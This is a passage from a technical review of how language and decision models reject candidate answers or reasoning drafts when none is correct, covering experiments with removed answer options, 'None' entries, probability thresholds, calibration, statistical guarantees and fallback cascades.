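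Qwen3-8B's low rate is less impressive than it looks because the rates exclude unfinished responses. It failed to finish 21% of its responses when the correct option was removed, compared with 6% on the original questions. It may have kept searching for the missing answer.

In two published responses, GPT-5-mini solved the problem but still chose a wrong answer. In one, it calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582. The option 1.581 had been removed, so it picked 1.618, which it described as the closest choice. In the other, it calculated the answer as 3 and noted that 3 was not listed. It then cited a similar, well-known problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer, and chose it.

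In both cases the model detected that its own answer was missing from the options. It seems to have treated the question as containing a mistake and tried to infer the intended answer. This makes sense in an exam, where one option is normally right, but not for a pool of drafts, which may all be wrong.

The test has a weakness, because a model can get the original question right by elimination without knowing the answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated how much elimination contributes to multiple-choice scores. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one long list and asked models to match each question to its answer. A model that had relied on eliminating a few weak options should do worse on this version than one that recognises the right answer, which should do as well as before. On questions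 about long passages, the best model lost 3 points and the weakest two lost 24. On MMLU-Pro, the best model lost 1 point. Elimination is therefore a smaller concern for strong models than for weak ones, and Kim and Jung reduced it further by using mathematics questions and asking for written reasoning.

Real pools with no correct answer also tend to come from harder problems than those in this test. GPT-5 failed to solve 38 of the 1,118 questions reliably and, judging from the reported rates, accepted a wrong option on about half of those. The corresponding figure for GPT-4.1-nano is about two thirds. A selector's false acceptance rate is therefore probably higher than the 10% seen on solved problems.

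### Instructions and penalties

Kim and Jung tested six of their models, excluding GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three different instructions. The first only told the model to maximise its expected score. The second told it to answer ABSTAIN if unsure. The third, used in the main test, told it that ABSTAIN was the answer if none of the choices was correct. The table gives the share of reliably solved questions on which each model chose a wrong option.

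| Model | Maximise the score | ABSTAIN if unsure | ABSTAIN if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Mentioning that every choice might be wrong cut false acceptances by 8 to 30 points compared with the first instruction. Telling the models to abstain when unsure had no consistent effect and made three of the six slightly or clearly worse. A likely reason is that a model is confident in its answer after calculating 1.582, and the instruction doesn't cover what to do when that answer isn't on the list.

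Changing the stated penalty for a wrong choice had almost no effect. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, no model's rate varied by more than 1.5 points. To see what the penalty should do, let $p$ be the model's probability that its chosen option is right and $c$ the penalty. Choosing the option has a higher expected score than ABSTAIN if

$$4p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{4+c}$$

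A model that followed the rule would need to be more than 11% sure to answer at the lowest penalty, 20% at the middle one and 33% at the highest. The model's confidence may rarely have fallen between those thresholds, especially if its reasoning had led it to conclude that 6 was the intended answer. The result shows that modest penalties don't fix the problem, but not what a penalty of 50 points would do. The penalty was also only stated in the prompt, whereas a penalty during training would change the model itself.

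Designers who include a None entry like SCoT's have already taken the more effective of these two measures, because the entry, much like the third instruction, indicates to the selector that the list may contain no right answer.

### Reasoning before the choice

Some models did much worse without written reasoning. When Kim and Jung asked for an immediate answer, the share of wrong choices on reliably solved questions rose from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These models also solved far fewer of the original questions without written reasoning, so the percentages before and after the change cover different sets of questions. GPT-5-mini's share barely changed, probably because it reasons internally whether or not the prompt asks for it.

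In the experiment by Góral and colleagues, too, step-by-step reasoning greatly increased how often models pointed out that both options were wrong. These findings are discouraging for a selector like SCoT's, which must choose in a single forward pass.

### A printed option and a written permission

A system can let a selector reject the candidates by printing None as one of the options or by mentioning in the instructions that it may answer "none". Eltahir and colleagues compared the two on questions about long passages. They grouped the questions in fives and deleted the right answers to two questions in each group. Eleven models then faced the same questions in three formats:

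- One long list pooled all the remaining options for the five questions, and the instructions allowed "none" for any question.
- Each question appeared separately with three options, and the instructions allowed "none".
- Each question appeared separately with three options and a fourth that said, "None of these answers is correct."

The models answered directly, with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting. The table shows six of them. A false answer means choosing any option when the right one is missing. A false abstention means choosing "none" when the right answer is listed, which corresponds to a false rejection. Eltahir and colleagues don't report false abstentions for the second format.

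| Model | False answers, pooled list | False answers, separate with instruction | False answers, separate with printed option | False abstentions, pooled list | False abstentions, separate with printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
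| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |

All eleven models gave fewer false answers in the format with a printed option than with the pooled list, and ten falsely abstained more often. But the pooled list is also longer and covers several questions. In the cleaner comparison, between the second and third formats, the printed option still lowered false answers for every model, by about 2 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and more than 50 for Qwen3-8B. On a smaller set of 95 passages from school exams, it helped ten of the eleven models, some only slightly.

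Weak models seem to depend most on having "none" as a listed option. Qwen3-8B almost never answered "none" when the instructions merely allowed it, but it chose a listed option with the same meaning on more than half of the questions where that was the right answer. Choosing a letter was presumably easier for it than departing from the usual answer format.

False abstentions also increased, and how much this matters depends on how often the right answer is missing. Here it was missing for two questions in five, while in SCoT's test one pool in ten was all-wrong. If Qwen3-32B's rates for the printed option held for 1,000 pools in SCoT's proportion, it would correctly reject about 48 of the 100 all-wrong pools and falsely reject about 98 of the 900 others, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes.

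In the same experiment, a model's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would reject a list of wrong answers. In the pooled format, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right answer in 75.0% of cases when it was available, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 75.3%. When the right answer was missing, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a false answer in 27.8% of cases and Flash-Lite in 69.8%. Model size wasn't a reliable predictor either. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights gave false answers at least 87% of the time, and they ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

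Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was less reliable on harder material. With the pooled list, it gave false answers to 17% of the altered questions about passages, 31% of those from MMLU-Pro and 38% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What training changes

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three versions of multiple-choice questions, in which "none of the above" was absent, correct or wrong. In the more effective of their two training methods, the model learned to prefer the correct answer in pairs of its own answers.

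| Llama 3 8B on MMLU | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No such option | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |

Training doubled the model's accuracy when "none of the above" was right and lowered it by 9 points when the option was wrong. Before training, the model avoided the option, which effectively turned four-option questions into three-option ones, and part of the drop may only reflect the loss of that accidental advantage. The pattern was similar on GPQA, which wasn't part of the training: accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when the option was right and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong. The model probably became partly more willing to choose "none of the above", rather than better at recognizing when it applies.

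Research on reasoning models has mostly trained them on questions that can't be answered because information is missing, rather than on questions whose listed answers are all wrong. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single such problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first minutes.

Their method relies on the fact that a model behaves better when told that it may abstain. The student, which is the model being trained, writes 32 responses to the payphone problem without any such instruction. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, sees two extra sentences telling it to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it isn't. For each token the student has written, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student towards them. The loss is

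$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $c$ the extra instruction, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the teacher. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. The method needs no answer key.

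After ten training updates, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%. The instruction without training raised the figure to 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, nearly all because the model abstained when it should have answered. The test covered mathematics, history and science, so the effect wasn't limited to payphones. Qwen3-8B improved about as much, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained only 11 percentage points.

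Li and Gu argue that Qwen3-4B could already detect missing premises before training. Even when its reasoning identified a missing premise, the model still invented one and answered in more than 40% of cases. Training cut that share nearly tenfold. In a control experiment, they restored the missing rate to the payphone problem and trained on that version, and the model's ability to abstain didn't improve.

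GPT-5-mini did something similar when it wrote that 3 was not among the choices and then picked 6. If both cases come from a tendency to always give an answer, training against that tendency on unanswerable questions might also help a selector reject wrong drafts. Li and Gu don't test this, and they don't train a model to find the mistake in a draft.

### From short answers to long chains

The options in these experiments are short answers, usually a number, a phrase or a sentence. Applying the results to pools of reasoning chains is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect models to be better at rejecting a pool of wrong chains as well as reasons to expect them to be worse.

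Chains may make rejection harder because each one includes reasoning that supports its answer. The option "21" comes with no support, while draft D reaches 21 through steps that are nearly all correct. Several drafts can also reach the same wrong answer, whereas a multiple-choice question lists each wrong answer only once. A model that has calculated 19 can quickly check a list of numbers for it, but may need to read thousands of tokens to find the errors in five drafts. In *GRACE*, where the candidates were complete data analyses, the selector rejected only about one in ten all-wrong pools.

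Reasoning chains also have an advantage over bare answers, because a selector that can't solve a problem itself may still find an invalid step or an unfinished calculation in a chain. The prompt can also include the fact that the drafts come from a small model that often makes mistakes. This should weaken the assumption that one of the drafts must be the intended answer. That assumption seems to have misled GPT-5-mini.

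The percentages therefore poorly predict how often a selector will accept a wrong chain. The difference between models' ability to choose a right answer and their ability to reject a list of wrong ones is more likely to hold for selectors, because it appears in mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension, with and without written reasoning, and in models from several companies.

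## Rejection by menu, by separate checks and by threshold

A selector can reject a pool in three ways. SCoT's selector reads a menu of the n drafts plus a None entry and takes the most probable entry, rejecting the pool if that entry is None. A system can instead run a separate yes-or-no check on each candidate and reject the pool if no candidate passes. It can also compare a score with a fixed threshold, as *Vanguard* does for single steps of an agent's work.

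A menu selects the best entry, while separate checks and thresholds test whether a candidate is good enough. Suppose the selector sees only the wrong drafts B, C and D from the pens problem, and gives D a probability of 0.80, C 0.10, B 0.05 and None 0.05. The menu rule selects D, but a rule that rejects the pool whenever None reaches 0.03 would reject all three drafts. A separate check of D considers only whether 21 is the right answer, so D gains nothing from being better than B and C.

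Designers can also combine all three methods. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), a model samples several answers and picks the most probable one from a menu that also lists "None of the above". It then judges whether its pick is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "None of the above" on the menu. If these are 0.70 and 0.20, the score is 0.50, and the system rejects the answer if that is below a chosen threshold.

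### The same sums in three formats

*When the Right Answer Is Missing*, by Zhong, Li and Lai, compares all three methods on one model, Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder, Almeida (2026), presents it as a model for fast decisions inside software. Jev takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In that respect it resembles SCoT's selector. Tang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models* that Jev's architecture and training data aren't public, so outsiders can study only its answers.

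Zhong and colleagues wrote 100 sums of the form $a+b-c$, with three digits in the first number and two in the others. Each sum came with two menus of three numbers plus None. One menu held the right answer, a number 2 below it and a number 3 above it. In the other, a number 1 above the right answer took its place, so None was correct. Jev faced each menu in three formats:

- In the menu format, it chose among the three numbers and None.
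- In the Boolean format, it answered a yes-or-no question about each number, using a question type that Jev provides for this purpose.
- In the true-or-false format, it answered the same three questions, but each was a small menu with the entries "true" and "false".

In the last two formats, a problem counted as solved only if all three judgments were right. The table gives the number solved out of 100, first with Jev's default rule and then with a threshold tuned on 20 other problems of the same kind. Each purchase total is the product of two numbers plus a third.

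| Problem and format | Answer listed | Answer missing | Answer listed, tuned | Answer missing, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, menu | 99 | 7 | 97 | 79 |
| Sums, Boolean | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Sums, true or false | 61 | 27 | 86 | 90 |
| Purchase totals, menu | 94 | 24 | 86 | 79 |
| Purchase totals, Boolean | 73 | 76 | 87 | 97 |
| Purchase totals, true or false | 45 | 17 | 73 | 82 |

On sums, Jev almost always chose the right answer when the menu listed it, but rejected only 7% of the menus that didn't. The Boolean checks got 99% of those menus right. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, Jev picked 639 from a menu of 639, 642 and 644, but its Boolean answers rejected all three.

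Asking about each number separately was therefore not enough by itself, because the true-or-false format also did that and handled only 27% of the menus without an answer. The true-or-false scores ranked the numbers well, but the default cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place. A right number scored higher than a wrong one 98.5% of the time, yet Jev judged all three numbers correctly for only 88 of the 200 menus and accepted more than one number for 55.

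### What the controls rule out

To test whether Jev could use the None entry at all, Zhong and colleagues put the result of each sum in the question and left the menus unchanged. Rejection rose from 7% to 100%, and selection was also perfect. So Jev can compare a number with a list and choose None when it isn't there. The Boolean results show that it can also do the sums, and it failed only when a single menu choice required both the sum and the comparison.

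Renaming the None entry made little difference. Jev rejected 9% of the menus that had no correct answer when the entry was called "Other", and 6% when it was called "None of the above". Moving the entry hardly helped either. Zhong and colleagues tried None in four positions on 40 inventory problems that Jev had failed, and this fixed at most 5 of the failures.

Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that reasoned in writing before it chose, got every sum and every purchase total right, whether or not the menu included the answer. This shows that nothing in the menus prevents rejection, though it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since Qwen and Jev are different models. Qwen made a few mistakes when it had to look up a number in a record, all because it ran out of tokens.

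The menu design might have inflated Jev's selection score. When a menu held the right answer, that answer was always the middle of the three numbers, so a model could have found it without any calculation. Jev probably didn't do this, because it picked the lowest number in the example above and also recognised the right answers in the Boolean checks.

Very little calculation was enough to cause the failure. In a test on 50 problems, Jev rejected 66% of the menus that lacked the right answer when the problem had one addition or subtraction, and 4% when it had two. It rejected 56% when the two operations used single-digit numbers. Jev also rejected wrong numbers more often when they were further from the right answer. In inventory problems, rejection rose from 20% when the listed numbers were off by 1 to 5, to 88% when they were off by about 200. That would fit a model that estimates the result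 roughly and accepts anything nearby. But the Boolean checks got worse over the same range, from 100% to 84%, which rough estimation doesn't explain.

The failure also depended on the task. Jev made no mistakes on 64 problems about refund policies and 64 about logical eligibility, whether or not the menu included the answer. On problems that required rounding up to whole containers, it chose correctly 18 times out of 20 and rejected correctly twice.

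### A threshold of 0.03

When the right number was missing, Jev usually gave None a higher probability than when it was present, though seldom high enough to beat the numbers. Zhong and colleagues therefore replaced the menu rule with

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if } p_{\text{None}}\ge\tau\\ \text{the most probable candidate} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried every value of $\tau$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the 20 tuning problems and kept the one with the highest average of selection and rejection accuracy. For sums, this was 0.03. On the 100 test problems, it raised rejection accuracy from 7% to 79% and lowered selection accuracy from 99% to 97%, without retraining or extra calls to the model.

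Half of the menus in this test had no right answer. If Jev's None probabilities had been calibrated, the best threshold would have been near 0.5. It was 0.03, so the probabilities were far too low, although they still carried information. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found something similar with true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known. Jev's answers made more sense if it was assumed to suppress a third value, and recovering that value raised a median accuracy score from 0.771 to 0.978.

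Such a threshold is worthwhile only if enough pools are all-wrong. For sums, it loses 2 correct selections per 100 menus that hold the answer and gains 72 correct rejections per 100 that don't. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the threshold helps once more than 2.7% of pools are all-wrong. For purchase totals, it loses 8 and gains 55, so the break-even point is 12.7%. If one pool in ten were all-wrong, as in SCoT's test, the threshold would lower the share of right decisions on purchase totals from 87.0% to 85.3%, because it was tuned for an even split between all-wrong pools and the rest.

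### Other single-pass selectors

Jev's results suggest that in selectors like SCoT's, the probability of a None entry may be a usable signal even if None is never selected, so a designer should record it before concluding that the selector can't reject. They also suggest that a model that can verify a candidate may still accept a wrong one from a menu.

These results prove neither point for SCoT, because Jev is one closed model that chose among bare numbers and had no training on these menus, whereas SCoT's target learned to use its None entry. Drafts also contain worked calculations. Jev rejected perfectly when given the correct result, but the results in drafts may be wrong.

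A test in *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Jev read a log of a user joining and leaving projects, followed by a one-line summary of where the user had ended up. When the summary left out the last change and so contradicted the log, Jev still followed the summary in 61% to 100% of cases, depending on the log. A draft with one wrong step could mislead a selector in the same way. When asked whether such summaries were correct, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 74% of the outdated ones in a single pass and 95% when it could reason first.

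Yang and colleagues also gave Jev the option of handing a question to a stronger model, on 738 real decisions. Jev got 40 of these wrong and used the option on only 3 of the 40. They compared this with a threshold on Jev's highest probability, set to hand over the same share of questions. Jev was right on 95.5% of the questions it kept under the threshold, against 94.5% with the option. The threshold also did better for all but one of the open models they tested. But a threshold helps only if the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. On the log questions, a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one 83% of the time when the mistake was Jev's own. When the mistake followed an outdated summary, the figure was 53%, barely better than chance.

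How often a model chooses None also depends on how plausible the other options are. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev and two similar models, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. They chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases when every listed option came from an unrelated question, but in only 7% to 37% of legal cases where none of the listed human-rights articles had been violated. Wrong drafts always address the right question, so choosing among them is more like the legal cases.

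Scores from ordinary language models may be harder to threshold than Jev's. *JevCascade* (2026) used a model's option scores on one menu to predict its results on another. The predictions were off by about 0.5 points for decision models and by 1.6 to 15.8 points for two Qwen3 models. An ordinary language model, such as SCoT's selector, receives a different prompt whenever the menu changes, which can shift all its scores.

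### A share of the menu is not a probability of being right

Correct drafts in a menu split the probability between them, so five correct drafts get at most 0.2 each if the model treats them alike. A rule that accepts only drafts above 0.5 would reject all five. A threshold on None avoids this problem, because None's probability doesn't depend on how the drafts divide the rest.

Real models don't even give identical options equal shares. Munot gave the three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct option. On average, the copy with the largest share got 17 to 79 percentage points more than the copy with the smallest, depending on the model and the task. Liquid d1 chose the first copy at least 97% of the time.

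Adding a clearly wrong option can also change the odds between the other options. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, asked Jev to classify customer messages and added one option from an unrelated subject. The new option received at most 0.1% of the probability, but the odds between the right label and the most likely wrong one typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. The effect was larger when the list of options was longer.

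Separate yes-or-no questions removed nearly all of this dependence, but the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 points less often than the label Jev chose from the menu. That is an argument for the 2023 hybrid, which uses the menu to choose a label and then a separate question to check it.

The separate scores also need calibration. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* describes a test in which models judged the same text for 28 emotions, one at a time.

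In that 2026 evaluation, Jev and two open models answered "yes" too often, because a question about one emotion doesn't show that only one or two usually apply. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the probability a model assigned to its own answer being true was relatively poorly calibrated without example questions in the prompt, and better calibrated with 20.

### Where to set the threshold

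If a score is calibrated, the right threshold follows from what a mistake costs, as in Kim and Jung's test with penalties. When a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $L$ and no answer is worth 0, a candidate that is right with probability $p$ has an expected value of $p-L(1-p)$. Accepting it beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 0.8, and at nine times it is 0.9. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the system should always answer.

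C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 in a slightly different form. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives it using a loss of 1 for an error and a fixed penalty $\alpha$ for passing the case on. The best policy is then to pass the case on when the top probability is below $1-\alpha$. The two forms agree when $\alpha=1/(1+L)$.

The menu rule does not account for these losses. It accepts a draft with probability 0.30 if None has 0.29 and the other drafts have less. Even if only one entry can be right and the probabilities are calibrated, that draft is wrong 70% of the time, so accepting it has an expected value of −0.4 when $L=1$.

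With a fallback, a rejection is worth more than zero. Let the fallback be right with probability $a$, and let its time and computation cost $c$, measured in units of one right answer. Accepting is better when

$$p-L(1-p)>a-L(1-a)-c$$

which simplifies to

$$p>a-\frac{c}{1+L}$$

The stronger model should therefore accept a draft only if the draft's chance of being right exceeds the fallback's chance minus an allowance for the fallback's cost. Suppose the fallback is right 80% of the time and costs a tenth of a right answer's value. The threshold is 0.70 if wrong answers earn nothing, and 0.75 if each one loses as much as a right answer gains. An appendix to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves the version with $L=0$, in which a system should defer to a second model when that model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than $c$.

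The value of $a$ has to be the fallback's accuracy on the problem at hand. A target model that solves 80% of all problems may solve only 40% of those whose drafts look bad, because those problems tend to be hard. On those problems, it is better to accept a draft that has a 50% chance of being right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) accounts for this by training a small model to estimate the chance that the first model is wrong *and* the larger one right.

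A system that can also return no answer should return a draft only if its expected value is higher than that of both the fallback and abstaining. If a wrong answer loses four times what a right one gains, and the draft has a 50% chance of being right and the fallback 60%, both have negative expected values, so abstaining is best.

### False passes in larger pools

A separate check that works well on single chains can work badly on a pool. If it wrongly passes a share $f$ of wrong chains, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ wrong chains passes is

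$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If every chain in the pool is wrong and the check passes each one independently with probability $f=0.1$, the chance that at least one passes is 10% for one chain, 41% for five and 65% for ten. To keep that chance at 10% for a pool of five, the check must pass no more than about 2% of wrong chains.

With the default cut-off, Jev's Boolean checks of purchase totals wrongly accepted at least one number in 24 of the 100 menus that didn't list the answer. If the mistakes were independent, each number had about a 9% chance of being wrongly accepted. With a cut-off of 0.90, the checks wrongly accepted a number in only 3 of these menus. The stricter cut-off also improved results when the answer *was* listed, from 73% to 87%, because fewer wrong numbers passed along with the right one.

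In real pools, the mistakes are rarely independent. If all five drafts contain the same error and the check gives them all the same verdict, the pool is as risky as a single chain, so the figure stays at 10%.

The formula has the same form as the one for coverage, and extra drafts raise both quantities. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the coverage formula to decide how many candidates to draw. Their system selects example questions to put in a model's prompt. A trained judge estimates whether each randomly drawn set of examples will lead to a right answer, and the system accepts the first set above a threshold. If none passes within the budget, it uses a random set and attaches a warning. Stopping at the first pass saves computation, but with reasoning chains, a wrong draft that passed early would keep the system from evaluating a better one.

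### Why a pass means less when right drafts are rare

Suppose the same check passes 90% of right chains and 10% of wrong ones. How often is a chain that passes actually right? The answer depends on the share $\pi$ of drafts that are right to begin with:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of 1,000 drafted chains are right, 450 of the 500 right chains pass, along with 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so a passing chain is right 90% of the time. If only one in twenty is right, 45 of the 50 right chains pass, along with 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so a passing chain is right 32% of the time. The check has the same error rates in both cases, but the second batch contains far more wrong chains, so more of them pass.

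By Chow's rule with $L=1$, a system should accept a passing chain in the first case and reject it in the second. When one draft in twenty is right, the check could pass only about 0.5% of wrong chains if 90% of passing chains are to be right. Adding a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the share of passing chains that are right from 32% to 81%. Repeating the check with the same model would help less, since the model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

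A system that uses the same check for easy and hard problems therefore needs a stricter threshold for the hard ones, or a score that already accounts for difficulty.

### Thresholds on new tasks

A threshold tuned on one kind of problem can fail on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tuned None thresholds for Jev on several text-classification tasks, allowing at most 5% false rejections on the tuning examples. The threshold tuned on a task about encyclopedia entries was 0.06. On a task about emotions, it rejected 92.2% of the lists without the right label, but also 69.3% of the lists that had it. The threshold tuned on the emotions task was 1.00, which never rejects a list. A threshold tuned on 80 labelled pairs of lists from a news task rejected 82.5% of the lists without the right label on that task, with 3.3% false rejections.

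The number of candidates also matters. In the same study, the open decision model Laya sorted requests to a virtual assistant, some of which did not fit any supported category. As the list grew from two candidates to ten, the share of unsupported requests Laya rejected rose from 83% to 99%, but its false rejections rose from 15.2% to 48.8%. Jev's false rejections stayed near 3%, but the share of unsupported requests it rejected fell from 84% to 75%. The lists differed in more than length, so length may not be the only cause. Still, a threshold tuned on pools of two drafts needs to be retested on pools of eight.

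As an alternative to a threshold, Yang and colleagues marked the training questions that a model had got wrong and taught it to hand those over. A tuned threshold was still slightly better where labelled examples from the task were available, but the trained model was steadier on an unfamiliar source. One threshold, carried over to a set of yes-or-no medical questions, caught 2% of the errors, while the trained model caught 71%. The threshold did badly because the higher of two probabilities can't fall below 0.5.

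### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Tuning finds a threshold that worked on past examples. Several methods go further and limit the error rate among the answers that a system will accept in future. A common version works like this:

1. Collect labelled pools of the kind the system will face. For each one, record the selector's score for its best candidate and whether that candidate is right.
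2. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the accepted candidates $m$ and the wrong ones among them $k$.
3. Compute an upper limit $u$ for the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta$, for example 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}u^j(1-u)^{m-j}=\delta$$

4. If $u$ is below the target, loosen the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

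The fixed order matters because someone who tried 200 thresholds and kept the best-looking one would often pick one that did well by chance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes this kind of sequential testing as part of a framework called Learn Then Test, which also allows other corrections for testing many thresholds.

Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a fair amount of data. Certifying a rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 accepted candidates, even with no errors. With 2 errors among 100, the observed rate is 2%, but the upper confidence limit is 6.2%, so the threshold does not meet the 5% requirement.

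*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson limits to language-model judges. It sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, so it accepts more verdicts than a judge that can only abstain. In all its tests, the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target. *SCOPE* (2026) also keeps this error rate below a target, for judges that compare two responses. It adapts conformal risk control and measures uncertainty using both orders of the pair.

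*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has a setting closer to a pool of drafts. A judge reads several responses and makes a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the one people prefer. It then picks a single winner if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. But the paper defines the right answer as the preferred response, and every pool has one, so the guarantee covers ranking but not rejection. In the pool of B, C and D, the judge could certify D as the best draft even though D is wrong. To cover rejection, the labels in the first step have to record whether the candidate is correct.

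Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all accepted answers. If pools in which every draft is wrong are rare, a selector that never rejects can still meet a lenient target, so a designer who cares about those pools should test the selector on them separately.

A guarantee also doesn't make the score more informative. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats choosing a threshold and learning when to refuse as separate tasks. If the score is poor, a system can meet a strict target only by rejecting most of its pools, including many that contain a correct chain. The guarantee also assumes that future problems resemble the labelled ones, and Jev's 69.3% false rejections on the emotion task show how much results can change when the problems differ.

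## What rejection gains and costs on hard problems

A correct rejection stops a wrong answer, but it leads to a right one only if the fallback succeeds. The accuracy gain from rejection therefore depends on the fallback as well as the selector.

### The accuracy of a system with a fallback

Let $c$ be coverage. When the pool holds a correct chain, the selector picks a correct one with probability $s$ and rejects the pool with probability $f$. It rejects an all-wrong pool with probability $r$. The fallback gives the right answer with probability $a_1$ after a false rejection and $a_0$ after a correct rejection.

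A pool with a correct chain can lead to a right answer directly, with probability $s$, or through a false rejection that the fallback repairs, with probability $f a_1$. An all-wrong pool can lead to a right answer only if the selector rejects it and the fallback succeeds, which has probability $r a_0$. Weighting each kind of pool by how common it is gives

$$\text{accuracy}=c\,(s+f a_1)+(1-c)\,r\,a_0$$

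Suppose coverage is 60% and the fallback solves 30% of the problems whose pools contain no correct chain. If the selector rejects half of these pools, its correct rejections add 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, to accuracy. If it rejects a tenth, these rejections add 1.2 points.

False rejections reduce this gain. Let $s=0.8$, $f=0.1$ and $a_1=0.7$. Without a None option, the selector would have to choose a chain from each pool it now falsely rejects. If it chose as accurately from these pools as from others with a correct chain, it would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the fallback. False rejections would then lower overall accuracy by 1.1 points. With $r=0.5$, a None option still raises overall accuracy from 53.3% to 58.2%. With $r=0.1$, it raises accuracy only to 53.4%, which hardly justifies the extra computation.

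More generally, let $h$ be the selector's chance of picking correctly from the pools it falsely rejects. Rejection raises accuracy when

$$(1-c)\,r\,a_0 > c\,f\,(h-a_1)$$

Selectors probably tend to reject doubtful pools, so $h$ is likely lower than the selector's usual success rate. If the fallback does at least as well as the selector on those pools, false rejections add time but don't reduce accuracy.

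### Difficulty cuts both ways

If a selector rejected every all-wrong pool, these correct rejections would add $(1-c)\,a_0$ to accuracy, which is the share of problems that every draft gets wrong and the fallback gets right. Harder problems raise $1-c$ but lower $a_0$, so the gain tends to be largest at medium difficulty. The values of $c$ and $a_0$ in this table are invented to show the pattern.

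| Problems | Coverage $c$ | Fallback accuracy $a_0$ | Gain if $r=1$ | Gain if $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Middling | 60% | 30% | 12.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Very hard | 10% | 5% | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |

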